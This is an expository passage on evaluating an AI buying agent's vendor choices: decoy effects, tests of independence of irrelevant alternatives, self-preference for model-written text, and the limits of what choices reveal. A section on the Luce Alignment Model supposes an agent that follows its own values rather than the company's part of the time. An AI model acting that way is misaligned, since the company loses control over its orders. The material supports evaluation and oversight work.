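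A decoy can reverse a choice even if the agent's weights on price and speed never change. Suppose the agent gives an offer 0.55 points for each rival it beats on price and 0.45 for each rival it beats on speed. Alder beats Birch on price and loses on speed, so Alder wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If Cedar then joins with an offer of $414 in five days, Alder beats two rivals on price and none on speed, so it scores 1.10. Birch beats one on price and two on speed, so it scores 1.45 and wins. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for a chooser that combines rankings across a fixed set of attributes.

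Older language models, at least, show these effects too. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) looked for the attraction effect in choices between products, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested it in recruitment. In one of the hiring prompts, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had to choose a nurse. The prompt described clinical decision-making and patient care as equally important. One candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. The decoy had two and five years, less than the first candidate in both skills but more than the second in patient care.

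Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choices over all six orders of the candidates. In all six occupations they tested, adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the candidate who beat it. GPT-4 showed the same effect in five. For the sixth, mechanical engineers, GPT-4 showed it once the decoy had the same degree as the favoured candidate. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by also sending in a weaker, fake CV. A vendor could do the same with a second, slightly worse offer.

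*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found similarity, attraction and compromise effects in several GPT models. It also found repulsion, in which a decoy hurts the option it resembles, so an evaluator can't assume in advance whether a decoy will help or hurt that option. Even in people, the direction depends on the attribute. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023) found attraction when options differed in a visible quantity, such as a bottle's volume, and repulsion when they differed in a quality such as colour.

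### Measuring the shift

To test IIA, the evaluator measures the log-odds of Alder against Birch without Cedar, adds Cedar, and measures them again:

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{P(\text{Alder}\mid\text{three offers})}{P(\text{Birch}\mid\text{three offers})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{Alder}\mid\text{two offers})}{P(\text{Birch}\mid\text{two offers})}.$$

Under IIA, $\Delta L$ is zero. The evaluator should use both orders of the pair and all six orders of the trio, or a position effect could look like an effect of Cedar.

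Random variation makes $\Delta L$ differ from zero even when Cedar has no effect. To correct for this, the evaluator can measure each menu twice. Let $n_2$ be the difference between the two measurements of the two-offer menu and $n_3$ the difference for the three-offer menu. The evaluator then averages

$$\Delta L^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

over many such comparisons. Each repeat difference contains the noise of two measurements, so half its square is, on average, the noise that one measurement adds to $\Delta L^2$. What remains is the average squared effect of the third offer. If $\Delta L^2$ averages 0.13, $n_2^2$ averages 0.03 and $n_3^2$ averages 0.05, the result is 0.09, and the typical shift is its square root, 0.30. This is a root-mean-square figure, so shifts towards Alder and towards Birch do not cancel out.

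Testing an agent that returns only choices takes many runs. If the agent picks Alder in about 60 percent of the choices between Alder and Birch, detecting a log-odds shift of 0.3 on one menu with 80 percent power takes roughly 730 such choices with Cedar and 730 without. Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 6,500 each. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Luce considered a simple test of this kind in the book that introduced his rule and calculated that it would require thousands of observations.

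Economists have since developed formal tests, most of which compare a model's coefficients with and without one of the options. Seshadri and Ugander report that, in simulations, these tests often rejected IIA when it was true and failed to reject it when it was false, even with very large samples.

IIA is hard to test partly because it covers every possible menu, and a violation could occur in only one of them. Seshadri and Ugander proved that the number of observations needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the square root of the total size of all the menus under test. For 40 vendors, that square root is about 40 if the evaluator tests only pairs, but about 4.7 million if the evaluator tests every combination. It therefore makes sense to test IIA on the kinds of menu the company uses.

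### The copy test

The most revealing third option is a copy of one already there. Suppose the agent picks offer A with probability 0.60 and offer B with probability 0.40, and the evaluator adds an exact copy of B. Luce's rule gives each option a fixed strength and divides the choices in proportion. The strengths are now 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, so the probability of A falls to

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.40 + 0.40} \approx 0.43.$$

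Luce's rule gives the two copies of B a combined 0.57, although the second copy adds nothing new to the menu. The economist Gerard Debreu used an example of this kind to criticise the rule in 1960. If the copies instead split B's original 0.40, A stays at 0.60 and each copy receives 0.20. Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, in which a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature, predicts this split.

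Under Luce's rule, the log-odds of A against the original B stay at 0.41, and the log-odds of A against both copies together fall by ln 2, or 0.69. If the two copies instead split B's original share of choices, the log-odds of A against the original B rise by 0.69, and the log-odds of A against both copies together stay at 0.41.

This matters to the company because it determines whether a vendor can win more orders by listing the same offer more than once. If the agent follows Luce's rule, Birch could raise its share from 40 to 57 percent by listing its offer twice, and to 73 percent by listing it four times.

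### The test of Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju ran these tests in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis, fixing both before they collected the data. They made 299,463 calls to the model, and the four main experiments cost $6.79.

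Jev sorted bank customers' messages and other requests by purpose, and news stories by topic. For each text, Rajput and colleagues compared the right label with the strongest wrong one. They then added one of five kinds of label: unrelated, random, similar to the right label, similar to the wrong one, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They measured the resulting shifts only on the 647 texts for which Jev had given both original labels a probability of at least 5 percent.

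Every kind of label changed the odds. On the two main datasets, the typical shift in log-odds, after subtracting run-to-run noise, ranged from 0.20 for unrelated labels (multiplying the odds by about 1.2) to 0.52 for paraphrases (about 1.7). Unrelated labels moved the odds even though they received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. The shifts persisted when Rajput and colleagues replaced the labels' names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the meaning into a description.

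Labels similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts, and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.10 on average. Labels similar to the right answer had no clear average effect when they came last in the list. The paraphrases gave a result between the two predictions of the copy test:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
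| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| Prediction of Luce's rule | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Prediction if copies share | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The right label kept nearly all its probability, so listing the wrong answer twice would add little to that answer's probability. Jev did not give the two wordings equal probability, and in a quarter of cases it gave the paraphrase more than the original.

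The distortion also grew with the number of options. When Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to the list, the typical shift was 0.26 with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 could move a probability of 0.70 to anywhere between 0.46 and 0.86. When the added labels were relevant, the typical shift with 255 options was 0.80.

Small changes in odds often leave the top choice the same. On the banking messages, adding an ordinary label changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 percent of cases, and adding a paraphrase changed it in 15 percent. Longer lists can still make a model choose worse. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right software tool 93.1 percent of the time when the list's length varied with the request, and 87.1 percent of the time when it always saw five tools.

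Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding other options then moved the odds by less than 0.02. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than the ordinary method. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the ordinary method. Comparing the options seems to help Jev choose correctly.

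These results come from one version of one model, on sorting tasks that have right answers. The study did not test for the attraction effect using a clearly inferior decoy, or for the compromise effect. An agent choosing between vendors could show larger or smaller shifts.

### Adding a clearly worse investment

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA on choices that do depend on preference. They offered each of their twelve models two investments, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Their score is

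$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|\Delta L|}},$$

which is 1 if the log-odds between the original two stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If every menu had the average score, these figures would correspond to shifts of about 2.7 and 0.16.

A large shift in log-odds need not change many choices. If a model's preference for one investment rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, the log-odds change by 2.3, but fewer than one choice in 100 changes. Consistent with this, Buchanan and Foster found that the instability affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent between options. Random error also lowers the score for the closed models whose choice rates came from samples, because the formula counts changes in either direction.

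The scores also depend on how strongly a model responds to the investments. Dividing the shift by the model's responsiveness expresses it as a change in expected return. Gemma 4's shift of 2.7 then equals about 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's shift of 0.16 equals about 4.1. By this rough conversion, Llama is more easily swayed than Gemma 4, even though it has the best IIA score. For the box-buying agent, the evaluator should likewise divide the shift by the price coefficient and report the result in dollars.

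Buchanan and Foster suggest that position sensitivity causes much of the problem. Their test with identical investments gives a model 1 if it picks each label equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and had the worst IIA score. But the link looks weak across all twelve models, with a correlation of only about 0.24 between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 with identical investments and 0.802 for IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 and 0.327, so an evaluator should run both tests.

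### Cues in the surrounding text

The odds between two offers can also change when only the text around the menu changes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products in about 140,000 trials. Some prompts contained only a statement that the user needed the product. Others added a cue that associated the purchase with enjoyment, such as paying with a gift card, or with a practical need, such as paying from a checking account.

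The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version with an enjoyment cue as with a practical one. Calling the purchase a treat instead of an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, raising the premium share by 248 percent. The gift card raised it by 36 percent. Without a cue, the models chose much as they did with an enjoyment cue, so an evaluator who tested only neutral prompts would find a preference for premium goods that practical cues could greatly reduce.

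Enjoyment cues tend to make people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 percent of the model-cue combinations showed both changes. The models still responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the premium version's price relative to the standard version's lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised its share by 44 points.

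The cues had the largest effect when a model was uncertain without them. Sun and colleagues also placed eight example purchases before a neutral question. The average premium share was 49 percent when all eight had practical cues and 74 percent when all eight had enjoyment cues. The examples involved other products and did not show which option was chosen. Earlier orders in a session could influence a box-buying agent in the same way.

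Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced sensitivity to the cues. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B, but the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Reasoning made two of the four Qwen models more sensitive. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated grocery store, more reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product but more likely to follow a cue about what other people buy.

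Responding to a cue can be reasonable, since a user who mentions a treat may well want something better than usual. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants. The company should specify in the brief which cues its agent may use, as it does for attributes.

### Imitating or hiding a preference for a vendor

Suppose the box-buying agent has no preference between vendors and picks Alder's and Birch's offers equally often. Birch then adds a second, slightly worse offer to every bid. The agent now picks Birch's main offer 58 percent of the time, its second offer 2 percent and Alder's offer 40 percent, so Birch receives 60 of every 100 orders. A conditional logit would attribute the shift to Birch's name and give it a weight of ln(58/40), or 0.37. With a price coefficient of −0.10 per dollar, the name would appear to be worth $3.70.

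Similar offers can also make an agent appear to favour a vendor when it doesn't. Suppose Birch and Cedar make identical offers, Alder makes a different one, and the agent is indifferent between the two kinds. If Birch and Cedar split the half of the orders that goes to their kind, Alder receives 50 percent and they receive 25 percent each. An evaluator who expected each vendor to get a third would wrongly conclude that the agent favours Alder.

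A context effect can also hide a real preference. Suppose Alder's name adds 0.41 to the log-odds, so that the agent picks Alder in 60 percent of equal pairs. The evaluator adds Cedar to every menu to make the test look more natural, but Cedar's offer happens to be a decoy that shifts the log-odds by 0.41 towards Birch. The two effects cancel, and the agent picks Alder and Birch equally often. If Cedar rarely bids in practice, the agent will still favour Alder in the company's real orders.

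In this example, swapping the names while keeping the offers fixed separates the effect of the name from that of the decoy. With Alder's name on the offer that the decoy helps, the log-odds in Alder's favour are 0.82, and Alder wins 69 percent of the choices between the two. Averaging 0.82 with the 0 from before the swap recovers the 0.41 effect of the name. In the earlier example, swapping the names would give Alder the two offers and 60 percent of the orders, showing that the second offer matters and the name doesn't.

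The swap measures the effect of the name only on the menu tested. An agent might ignore names when comparing two offers but rely on them when comparing eight, and analyzing the pairs could not reveal this.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to test the agent on menus like those it will see in use. The evaluator can take the number of offers, their prices and any near-copies from the company's past bids, then assign vendor names at random and report each name's average effect, which does not depend on IIA. This approach can also cover menus with several inferior options, which real shoppers may face, whereas research on decoys in people has mostly used three options (Devine et al., 2025). But the result can become outdated if the company finds new suppliers or if vendors learn to submit decoys.

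The evaluator can instead test several kinds of menu and report the range. Alder's name might be worth $4 in pairs, $6 in menus of five and $1 when another vendor nearly matches Alder's offer. Reporting "$1 to $6, depending on the menu" shows that the agent consistently favours Alder but by varying amounts, which a single average would hide. If the sign changed, the company would need to know which menus favour Alder and which count against it.

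Some preferences hold across menu sizes. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) studied how models choose between software tools with different descriptions. Models preferred tools that list each input as a separate parameter. With five tools, the estimated preference was positive in all ten combinations of model and task, and clearly positive in eight. The other two estimates were large but imprecise because the models nearly always made the same choice. Tests with pairs of tools were less informative about other features. In one task, when the two tools differed only in their names or their servers' names, all five models picked the first tool at least 92 percent of the time, so the test could hardly show whether those names mattered.

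A more ambitious remedy is to fit a model in which the options affect each other. The universal logit, which McFadden and colleagues introduced in 1977, lets an option's utility depend on the whole menu. It can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, so a good fit is no evidence of a stable preference. A simpler version allows only pairwise effects:

$$V_i(S) = v_i + \sum_{k \in S,\ k \ne i} w_{ik},$$

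where *S* is the menu, $v_i$ is the option's own utility and $w_{ik}$ is the change that option *k* causes. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, show how to estimate a model of this kind from choices. In the decoy example, Birch's second offer would have a *w* of 0.37 on its main offer, and Birch's name would no longer need a weight.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three effects appear in such models. A decoy has a positive effect on the option that beats it, and a similar option has a negative effect on its rival. The compromise effect needs an extra term for two options acting together, because an option is in the middle only when there are extremes on both sides. *DeepHalo* uses a neural network that lets the analyst choose how many options can interact at once.

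A mixed logit can't replace these models. It can violate IIA, but *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) explains that the violations come from mixing several preferences, none of which depends on the other options available. A mixed logit therefore can't reproduce an attraction effect in which adding an option raises another option's share.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of vendors. With ten vendors, the pairwise model has ten utilities and 90 interactions, and allowing pairs of rivals to act together adds another 360. An evaluator can reduce the number by making the interactions depend on attributes, such as whether a similar but worse offer is present. For a company with a few regular suppliers, realistic menus and a reported range will probably be enough. If the bids vary widely, an interaction model could be worth the extra data,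 provided it predicts choices on new menus better than the ordinary logit does.

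## Telling a preference apart from its rival explanations

An agent that keeps choosing Alder's offers may expect Alder's boxes to be better, think the company wants it to use Alder, or like how Alder's offers are written. If two of these explanations predict the same choices in every menu the evaluator shows, repeating those menus cannot distinguish between the explanations. Economists say that such data do not identify the explanation. A different kind of data might, and which kind depends on the two explanations being compared.

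### Strength and noise

Suppose the company is deciding between two agents to buy its packing machines. The evaluator fits a conditional logit to each agent's choices:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price, per $1,000 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| Delivery, per day of delay | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| Alder's name | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Value of the name in money | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Value of the name in days | 1.7 | 1.7 |

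Y's raw coefficient for Alder is twice X's, which could mean either that Y prefers Alder more strongly or only that Y chooses less erratically. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that a logit cannot separate the strength of a preference from noise in the choices.

Shares of orders have the same problem. When the vendors' offers are otherwise equal, X picks Alder 60 percent of the time and Y picks it 69 percent. When Alder charges $4,000 more, X picks it more often than Y does, at 52 percent compared with 38 percent.

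The ratios in the last two rows don't depend on the noise, so they are the figures to compare across agents. A ratio to price can still mislead because it also changes when an agent cares more about money. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes an equivalent form of the logit that expresses the value of the other attributes in money. It cautions that differences in the price coefficient may reflect sensitivity to cost rather than noise.

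That is what happened here. Y's coefficients for the name and for delivery are both twice X's, but its price coefficient is four times X's. The two agents would therefore wait equally long for a machine from Alder, and Y differs only in giving price more weight relative to the other two attributes. The evaluator could not have seen this from menus that varied only price and name, so it helps to vary at least two attributes that the company cares about.

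### Belief and taste

Suppose the offers for boxes leave out damage rates, and the agent will pay up to $4 more to order from Alder than from Birch. It may value Alder's name itself at $4. Or it may expect 1 percent of Alder's deliveries and 3 percent of Birch's to arrive damaged, and count each damaged delivery as a $200 loss, which makes Alder worth 0.02 × $200 = $4 more. The agent places the same orders in both cases. The company would want to know which explanation is right, because accurate damage figures could correct a mistaken belief but would not remove a preference for the name.

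One way to separate the two is to ask the model for its beliefs and then estimate its preferences given those beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four kinds of medical diagnosis, including diabetes and heart disease. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model gave the probability *p* that the patient was ill. Separately, it chose to diagnose illness, to diagnose no illness, or to defer the decision. The expected costs of these choices are

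$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad p\,c_{\text{missed illness}}, \qquad c_{\text{defer}}.$$

Yamin and colleagues put these expected costs into a logit and found the values of *c* that best explained each model's decisions. They report only ratios of costs.

The decisions alone would not be enough to show how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, because they also depend on the probability it assigns to illness. Suppose a model that never defers is evenly split between diagnosing patients with certain symptoms as ill or healthy. If it gives those patients a 20 percent chance of being ill, it is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If it gives them a 50 percent chance, it is treating the two errors as equally bad.

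The fitted costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched between 61 percent (Llama) and 82 percent (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) of the models' decisions. The costs the models reported when asked about the task in general matched only 24 to 58 percent. This is further evidence against relying on an agent's account of its own priorities.

The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of random error in those probabilities and found that noise of about 10 percent changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. A consistent error would be more serious. If a model's stated probability is 20 percent but it acts as if the chance were 30 percent, the true cost ratio in the example is about 2.3, not 4.

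The researchers also found it hard to change a model's beliefs without changing its preferences. When the prompt included the model's own probability from an earlier session, 85 to 100 percent of its decisions matched the fitted costs, but the costs changed and the models became less willing to defer. Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. If it had changed only the models' beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the improvement in decisions from the correct probabilities and the old costs. Those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26), compared with a correlation of 0.75 when the researchers also let the costs change.

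For the box-buying agent, the evaluator should therefore ask about damage in separate sessions from the orders. The evaluator also needs menus in which the same vendor appears with different damage records, because otherwise the damage the agent expects (1 percent from Alder and 3 percent from Birch) always varies with the vendor's name. If the agent gives up $2 in those menus to avoid each percentage point of damage, the two-point gap in its expectations explains the whole $4. If it gives up only $0.50 per point, the gap explains $1, which leaves $3 to be explained by the name or by some other belief about Alder that the evaluator didn't ask about.

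### Obedience and own preference

An agent that sometimes follows the company's wishes and sometimes its own leaning can be hard to tell from one with a single, intermediate preference. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, offers a way to separate the two parts, called the Luce Alignment Model. It gives each option *x* in a menu *S* two positive values, *u* for the principal and *v* for the agent. The agent chooses *x* with probability

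$$\alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{U_S} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{V_S},$$

where $U_S$ and $V_S$ are the totals of *u* and *v* over all the options in the menu.

The agent's compliance, *α*, is the share of choices in which it follows the principal's values. Alignment is the similarity between *u* and *v*. Either full compliance or full alignment is enough by itself to make the agent choose as the principal would.

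Suppose the company values Alder, Birch and Cedar at 3, 1 and 1, the agent values them at 1, 1 and 3, and the agent follows each set of values half the time.

| Menu | Company's values alone | Agent's values alone | Agent's actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 37.5% |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 60%, 20%, 20% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

The odds of choosing Alder over Birch are 62.5/37.5, or 1.67, when only those two are offered, and rise to 2.0 when Cedar is added. When the agent chooses by its own values, it mostly picks Cedar, so the remaining choices of Alder or Birch come mostly from following the company, which prefers Alder. The mixture therefore violates IIA even though each set of values satisfies it.

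If the evaluator also knows the company's choices, this shift reveals the agent's compliance. Let *a* and *b* be the agent's shares for Alder and Birch, let *A* and *B* be the company's, and let the subscript give the number of vendors in the menu. Suleymanov's formula is then

$$\alpha = \frac{a_3 b_2 - b_3 a_2}{a_3 B_2 - b_3 A_2 + A_3 b_2 - B_3 a_2} = \frac{0.025}{0.05} = 0.5.$$

Subtracting half of the company's shares from the agent's and doubling the remainder gives 20, 20 and 60 percent, which are proportional to the agent's own values of 1, 1 and 3. The evaluator can invent a company and its choices, and give those choices to the agent as a guide.

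This works whenever the agent's choices differ from the company's. If they match in every menu, the data cannot show whether the agent shares the company's values or only obeys. The difference could matter later, because a small drop in compliance would do little harm if the agent shares the company's values but could do a lot if its own are very different.

Without the company's choices, the evaluator can't tell which values are the company's and which are the agent's, because swapping *u* with *v* and *α* with 1 − *α* leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suleymanov shows that when there are at least four options and the agent's choices violate IIA, those choices almost always reveal the two sets of values and their weights. But an evaluator might learn that the weights are three quarters and one quarter and still not know whether the agent mostly follows the company's values or its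 own. The even mixture above is harder still to identify, because it has only three options and because Suleymanov's method uses the difference between the two weights to match up the values.

The similarity effect could also explain the shift from 1.67 to 2.0. If Cedar's offer resembles Birch's, it may take more orders from Birch than from Alder. An agent with one set of values and a context effect of the right size would produce these percentages in both menus.

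Further menus can help decide between these explanations. Under the Luce Alignment Model, every set of menus that violates IIA must give the same *α*, and comparing Birch with Cedar in the example gives 0.5 again. A context effect would give the same value only by coincidence. The evaluator could also have the agent buy for an invented company that values the vendors at 1, 1 and 3, the same values the agent is supposed to hold. If the mixture explanation is right, the odds between Alder and Birch should then be even with or without Cedar. If Cedar draws orders away from Birch because their offers are similar, the odds should still shift when Cedar is added.

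These tests need roughly 2,750 independent answers per menu to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in odds from 1.67 to 2.0, and more to estimate *α* precisely. Suleymanov's results are proofs with invented examples, so it is an open question how well the model describes actual agents.

### Own output and shared taste

Agents often read text written by a language model, and it may matter whether they prefer model-written text in general or only their own. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The same models wrote the machine descriptions. The items were 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. According to an earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a model first answered freely, and a separate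 query then identified which item it had picked.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time. So better writing is an unlikely explanation, at least by those people's standards. But the comparison with human text doesn't show whether a model prefers its own text to that of other models.

The same question applies to a larger study of hiring, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), which used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text and similar in length to the original. Each model then saw two summaries of the same candidate and picked the stronger one.

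Eight of nine models favoured their own summaries over the human ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues controlled for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the five larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 points means that a model chooses its own summary 91 percent of the time.

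Comparisons between models gave much less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, DeepSeek by 28 points and GPT-4o by 39, so DeepSeek's choice may reflect the quality of the writing rather than self-preference. After the controls for writing quality, DeepSeek still favoured its own text by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama 3.3 70B's. When human judgements of quality replaced those controls, none of the three models showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's. That test was small, with three people judging 30 pairs for each comparison, and one estimate of 13 points had a margin of error of about 35.

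Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they recognise it. As evidence, they report that telling the models not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote a résumé reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own text over human text from 82 to 61 points, and Llama's from 79 to 30. But the same instruction would probably also weaken a general preference for model-written text, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

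Crossing every writer with every chooser does separate the two explanations. Suppose two models, P and Q, choose model-written text over human text at these rates:

| | P chooses | Q chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Text by P | 90% | 80% |
| Text by Q | 70% | 60% |

P picks its own text 90 percent of the time and Q's 70 percent, while Q picks P's text 80 percent of the time and its own 60 percent. Two differences account for all four figures: both models pick P's text 20 points more often than Q's, and P picks model-written text 10 points more often than Q does, whichever model wrote it. On average, the models pick their own text and each other's text equally often, 75 percent of the time, so neither has an extra preference for its own.

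*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* applied this analysis to the data that Laurito and colleagues had published, which contain all 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item. It modelled the share of choices that went to writer *i*'s text when model *j* chose as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j],$$

where *a* is the general appeal of a writer's text, *b* is a chooser's general taste for model-written text, and *γ* is the extra preference for its own.

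The estimate of *γ* was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The reanalysis reassigned the choosers' identities in all 120 possible ways to see how easily chance could produce this result, and 17 of the assignments gave a premium at least as large.

The 75 combined results varied about four times as much as random sampling of trials could explain, so the trials provide much less evidence than their number suggests. A regression that treated every trial as independent would have missed this and reported the combined premium as highly significant.

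Position also strongly affected individual comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time, well below its rate for other models' text. When the reanalysis excluded the items Llama had decided by position, the figure rose to 83 percent, slightly above the others. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might have concluded that Llama was biased against its own writing.

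The combined test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a 5-point premium, so these five models are unlikely to have a large preference for their own text. The test could easily have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only two come from the same developer. The author is Żatuchin, whose company has a commercial interest in the question.

The same analysis of a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues gave a premium of 15 points. Models in that study answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. A model's own passage repeated what it already believed, so the result may reflect its beliefs more than a preference for its own writing. Models also favoured passages by other models of the same family almost as much as their own.

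When two models' answers differ in content, the evaluator also needs an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. In other cases the bias was real but depended partly on style. Rewriting both models' answers in one attractive style reduced a small Llama model's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

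The panel agreed with human judges on 74 of 100 comparisons, but it would be a poor standard for comparing human text with model-written text because its members may share the preference being studied.

If Alder uses a language model to write its offers, the evaluator can have several models and a person write descriptions of the same boxes, then test the company's agent alongside agents built on other models. If the company's agent favors its own model's text more than the other agents do, vendors that use that model would have an advantage. A preference for AI-written text shared by all the agents would help every vendor that uses AI to write its offers, and switching to another agent would probably not remove it.

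### What choices alone cannot settle

All of these designs assume something about how the agent turns its values into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. It describes an agent by a reward function, which represents what the agent values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

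Suppose an agent always picks Alder when the offers are equal. It may value Alder and choose well, it may value Birch and reliably choose the option it likes least, or it may value neither and pick Alder out of habit. All three kinds of agent make the same choices from every possible menu, so even a complete record of their choices would not distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones, provided that the language for describing the explanations is reasonable. Reversing both the values and the planner takes very little extra description, so an agent that pursues its goals and one that has the opposite goals and works against them are about equally simple to describe. The explanation by habit is among the simplest, since it needs no values. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find sensible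 is more complex than these because it has to describe a person's particular biases. That argument is about humans and may not carry over to AI agents.

The conditional logit avoids the problem by assuming that the agent chooses options with higher utility more often. This assumption is sensible for a purchasing agent that usually takes the cheaper of two identical offers, but the agent's choices cannot prove it. They also cannot prove that the agent wanted a worse offer from Alder when it chose one, because Alder's name may have triggered a mistake. The company can still act on the finding, because swapping the names shows that the name changes the orders under either explanation.

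Missing records cause a more ordinary kind of ambiguity. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an assistant helps two simulated users choose headphones. It asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both say comfort, so it recommends the more comfortable pair. That pair is best for one user, but the other cares most about a third feature, which the question left out, and would have been better off with the other pair. The question, answer and recommendation are the same for both users, so no one can tell from the record which user the assistant served badly.

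When the data cannot support a single estimate, they may still support a range. Suppose the company's log covers 200 box orders. For 150 of them, it contains both offers, and in 18 of those the agent chose Alder although Birch's offer was better. For the other 50, it contains only the winning offer, which was Alder's 30 times. Alder therefore won with a worse offer in 18 to 48 of the 200 orders, or 9 to 24 percent. Estimating the rate at 12 percent, as in the 150 complete records, would require assuming that the incomplete records resemble them. Logging another 1,000 orders in the same way would not narrow the range much, but recording the losing offers would.

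*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) develops this approach for a company that sees only what its customers' agents bought. Two agents may book the same hotel, one for a guest who wants quiet and one for a guest who wants to be near a meeting. The hotel can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links. Gupta's method finds the lowest and highest values of an investment that are consistent with the records. If both are positive or both are negative, the company can decide whether to invest without knowing the customers' reasons.

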